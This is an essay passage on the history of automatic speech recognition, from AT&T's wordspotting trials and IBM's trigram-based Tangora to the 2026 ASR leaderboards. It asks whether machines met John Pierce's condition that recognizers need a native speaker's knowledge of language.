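AT&T held field trials in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville in 1991 and 1992, then announced that it would deploy the system. With wordspotting, the system successfully handled about 95 percent of the calls that were candidates for automation. Wilpon expected it to handle over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993, and valued automating operator services at well over $100 million a year. He worked for AT&T and the call volume was an estimate, but even a small fraction of that volume would have made the system economically sound.

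Other limited recognizers did badly. The telephone company NYNEX had a service that asked callers to say the number they had just dialled. Yashchin and Ortel (1991), in *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, reported that on 881 suitable recordings the service recognized 85 percent of single digits correctly but only 49 percent of complete strings. If errors were independent, 85 percent accuracy per digit would give only 32 percent accuracy on seven-digit numbers, so the errors probably clustered in certain calls. Pierce's economic argument holds up well for long strings of digits, but it fails for a single command when a human operator is available as backup.

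Pierce was therefore proved wrong about limited machines within twelve years. He had also expected them to stay very limited unless they understood what people said, and wordspotting involves almost no understanding. But as late as 1994, Wilpon called him "completely correct" about general transcription. AT&T's own relay service for deaf customers still employed operators to type what the hearing caller said, because no recognizer could follow fluent speech from every speaker on every topic.

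### IBM's statistical method

The route to general transcription began with the IBM group that Jelinek led from 1972. It treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words, W, and the voice and the recording equipment turn it into a sound, A. The machine has to work back from A to the most probable W. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the words given the sound is P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A). P(A) is the same whichever words the machine is considering, so it can ignore that term and choose the W that maximizes

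P(A|W) × P(W).

The acoustic model gives P(A|W), the probability that the words W would produce the sound A, and the language model gives P(W), the probability that someone would say those words.

For the acoustic model, IBM's program converted each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols. It represented each word as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that produce the symbols with different probabilities. The model could stay in a state for a shorter or longer time, which allowed for fast and slow speakers.

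The language model was easy at first, because the group used an artificial grammar and knew the probability of every sentence. The sentences were nonsense, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." In about 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence and had to estimate each sentence's probability, P(W). According to Jelinek, the linguist Stan Petrick had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead used trigrams, or three-word sequences, at the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting how often the three occur together in a large body of text.

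An invented example shows how this corrects an error. Someone says "pay the bill", but the sound fits "pay the pill" slightly better. In the training text, "pay the" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "bill" 50 times and never by "pill". The raw count would give "pill" a probability of zero, and the machine could then never type "pay the pill", even for someone who said it. IBM solved this problem by mixing the three-word frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

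- "Bill" follows "pay the" with frequency 0.05, follows "the" with frequency 0.001, and makes up 0.0002 of all words. Its probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.03032.
- "Pill" has frequencies of 0, 0.0001 and 0.00002. Its probability is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00002 = 0.000032.

The words "pay the" are common to both phrases, so their probability makes no difference to the choice.

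| Phrase | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay the pill | 0.000006 | 0.000032 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| pay the bill | 0.000004 | 0.03032 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The sound favours "pill" by three to two, but the product favours "bill" by more than 600 to one. The calculation does not represent what a bill is or why people pay one. The trigram table is close to a numerical version of William James's verbal associations, and it falls far short of the intelligence Pierce demanded.

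A trigram model also fails where a person would not. In "she swallowed it with water, so it must have been the pill", the two words before the last are "been the", which do little to rule out "bill". The useful clue is "swallowed", which is too far back for the model to use.

IBM named its system Tangora, after a typist who once typed 147 words a minute for an hour. By 1984 it could transcribe speech in roughly real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to train it on their own voices, then read aloud into a close microphone, pausing between words. Tangora therefore fell short of a phonetic typewriter, but it did a good part of that job using word counts.

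### Why Pierce did not expect this

Pierce was unusually well prepared to think of this method. The noisy channel is the basic problem of information theory, which he knew well from writing a book on it and working with Shannon. In 1948 Shannon had produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it followed the previous one. The ALPAC report raises the same puzzle, since the hopes it expressed were for linguistic theory rather than the statistics of text.

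Expert opinion may have discouraged Pierce. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that using Markov models for language was controversial. Linguists knew that no such model could fully describe a natural language, and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that anything so simple could represent higher-level knowledge. Huang, Baker and Reddy answer that a model can be a useful approximation without being a true description of language. That distinction seems obvious now, but it wasn't persuasive until there was a working machine.

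The practical obstacles were also much greater in 1969. Trigram counts require a great deal of machine-readable text, and IBM needed several specialized processors to run Tangora at close to the speed of speech. By the mid-1990s, researchers could estimate trigrams from more than 300 million words.

Even the information theorists at IBM did not think word counts would be enough. Jelinek says they were "sure" that a grammatical approach would be better, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of parsed English sentences to extract a grammar from it statistically. There had been little interest in combining information theory with linguistics, as Jelinek's own career shows. The linguist Charles Hockett encouraged him to come to Cornell in 1962 to work on this, but by the time Jelinek asked when they would start, Hockett had turned to composing operas.

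It is hard to blame Pierce for not predicting how well trigrams would work. His words "simply impossible" are harder to defend, because his own field offered a way to use partial knowledge of language, and nobody yet knew how much it could achieve.

### Dictation and its limits in the 1990s

Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a commercial program for dictating continuous speech, took 15 years to develop. Reddy and his co-authors, one of whom led the work, attribute the program's success more to simpler algorithms that ran in real time on ordinary desktop computers than to radically new ones. By the late 1990s, such systems had vocabularies so large that users could not tell which rare words were missing.

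Recognizers that did well on dictation still did poorly on conversation. In Lippmann's 1997 comparison, a good recognizer got 43 percent of words wrong on recordings of strangers chatting by telephone, while human transcribers got about 4 percent wrong. He also describes an experiment in which people held similar conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6 percent on the conversations and 28.8 percent on the readings. The words were the same, so the casual way people talk accounted for much of the difficulty.

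Noise was another weakness. Lippmann reports a test in which researchers added the sound of a car at about 60 miles per hour to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. At the highest noise level, the machine got 12.8 percent of words wrong even after adapting to the noise, while human listeners' error rate stayed near 1 percent.

Some researchers shared Pierce's doubts. Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, describes a colloquium where many speech researchers argued that the best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that similar systems would close the gap. Levinson disagreed. He compared their progress to adding epicycles to the old earth-centred astronomy, which improved its predictions without explaining why the planets moved. He thought researchers should make meaning the central problem, and that correct transcripts would follow.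 He expected slow improvement, but thought human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years.

Unlike Pierce, Levinson gave a date, between about 2035 and 2045. Lippmann's results on conversation supported Levinson's view that machines were still far behind people, but Levinson's advice about method has held up less well. The later gains came largely from neural networks and far more data. Reddy and his co-authors describe these as fitting into the existing statistical framework, with transcription still the goal.

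### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Current machines are far more accurate, and many of them need no training on the user's voice. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on shared recordings, with results updated to 27 March 2026. A system from the company Cohere had the lowest average word error rate on short English recordings, at 5.42 percent. These recordings include audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. On longer recordings, which include interviews by researchers studying how people speak, the best system averaged 7.32 percent.

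Error rates are lower still on some other tests. In September 2026 a system from the Chinese company StepFun took first place on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The system's predecessor had scored 4.7 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). The index is separate from the Open ASR Leaderboard, so StepFun's score cannot be compared directly with Cohere's.

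These rankings compare machines with each other, not with people. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird observe in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that public scores increasingly suggest human-level performance, but warn that some of the improvement may come from fitting systems to the tests. An average score over meetings and audiobooks is also a poor guide to how well a machine recognizes speech when several people talk at once in a noisy room.

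Results are worse for some speakers. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that a new open model developed for children's speech had a word error rate of 31 percent at ages three and four, 11 percent at ages five to seven, and 5 percent at 12 and over. It had the lowest error rate of the three models compared in every age group. The leaderboard's organizers have also begun to test unfamiliar accents more thoroughly. They had already added private recordings covering five accents, and in November Bezzam's *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced the addition of two more varieties of English.

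Speech recognizers also have trouble with words they cannot guess from context, such as the digits of a phone number, where knowing English is little help. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognizers on workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file paths and similar details. Two well-known systems had word error rates near 10 percent, but one preserved 87 percent of the critical values and the other 79 percent.

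### Was the native-speaker condition met?

The machines with the least knowledge of language did not do what Pierce had called impossible. Tangora took dictation from a cooperative user, and the recognizers of the 1990s, which still relied on trigrams, could not handle ordinary conversation. This weakens the argument that IBM and its successors refuted Pierce's condition for a phonetic typewriter by producing useful dictation by counting words.

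The opposite reading is that engineers succeeded only after they had met his condition. Many of the best systems now join a speech encoder, which analyses the sound, to a large language model trained on vast amounts of text. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* reported that such systems led in English accuracy. A large language model can use a clue like "swallowed" many words later, and its command of English is much closer to a native speaker's than a trigram table's is.

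But by March 2026 Cohere's system had taken the lead, and Srivastav and colleagues do not class the part of it that writes the words as a large language model. An IBM system that did use one was close behind, at 5.52 percent. The best system using a much simpler method, connectionist temporal classification, scored 7.40 percent. This method labels successive slices of sound without using the words it has already written, so it has no separate language model unless its builders add one.

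A defender of Pierce could reply, probably correctly, that these systems learn a good deal of English from their training transcripts. But if a machine's success is enough to show that it has the knowledge Pierce required, no machine could ever count against him. Rankings cannot resolve this, because the systems differ in size and training data as well as in their knowledge of language.

A better test keeps the acoustic model fixed and varies only the language model. Purves and Strong did something close to this in their 1976 paper *Computer Recognition of Continuous Speech*, which cited Pierce for the view that sound alone would not be enough. Their program's score fell from 65 percent to 35 percent when they removed its syntax rules and left only its dictionary of about a thousand words. They tested only 20 short utterances, so this was a drop from 13 correct to 7.

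Lippmann gives a larger example, from a task with a 1,000-word vocabulary. A recognizer that treated every word as equally likely at every point got 17 percent of words wrong. Adding a grammar that specified which words could follow which reduced this to 3.6 percent. Pierce was right that a machine needs help from language, but a great deal of that help came from a list of permitted word pairs, which is very different from a native speaker's knowledge.

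People needed help from grammar much less than the machines of the 1990s, which relied on it because they recognized speech sounds poorly. In a comparable test, listeners heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dike" and got only about 2 percent of the inserted words wrong. The recordings were clear and the listeners heard each sentence twice, but meaning could hardly have helped them. Pierce had attributed people's success mainly to what they know, and he underestimated how well they can recognize clear speech by sound alone.

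Pierce's account fits casual speech better. Lippmann describes an older experiment in which listeners heard fragments of secretly recorded conversation. They got about 45 percent of words wrong when the fragments lasted 0.3 seconds, but only 5 percent when they lasted two seconds. Longer fragments helped listeners adjust to the voice as well as guess the words, so knowledge of language explains only part of the improvement.

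Pierce's streetcar suggests another test, in which native listeners, fluent foreigners and machines all hear the same speech. A 1995 study came close, but its recordings were quiet. Native listeners got 2.6 percent of the words wrong in newspaper sentences, Dutch listeners 7.4 percent, and three good recognizers averaged 12.6 percent. The gap between native and Dutch listeners supports Pierce on human hearing, though the Dutch listeners may also have found English sounds harder to distinguish. The car-noise test included noise but did not separate native listeners from foreigners when it compared people with machines.

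We would learn much more from repeating these tests with current technology than from another leaderboard. Researchers could keep one modern speech encoder and its training recordings fixed, attach first a trigram model and then a large language model, and test both versions on the same noisy conversations as native and foreign listeners. If the trigram version matched the native listeners, Pierce's condition would be very hard to defend. If it did no better than the foreign listeners, and only the version with the large language model matched the native listeners, there would be a good case that the condition holds for noisy conversation, even though machines can transcribe clear dictation while falling well short of it.
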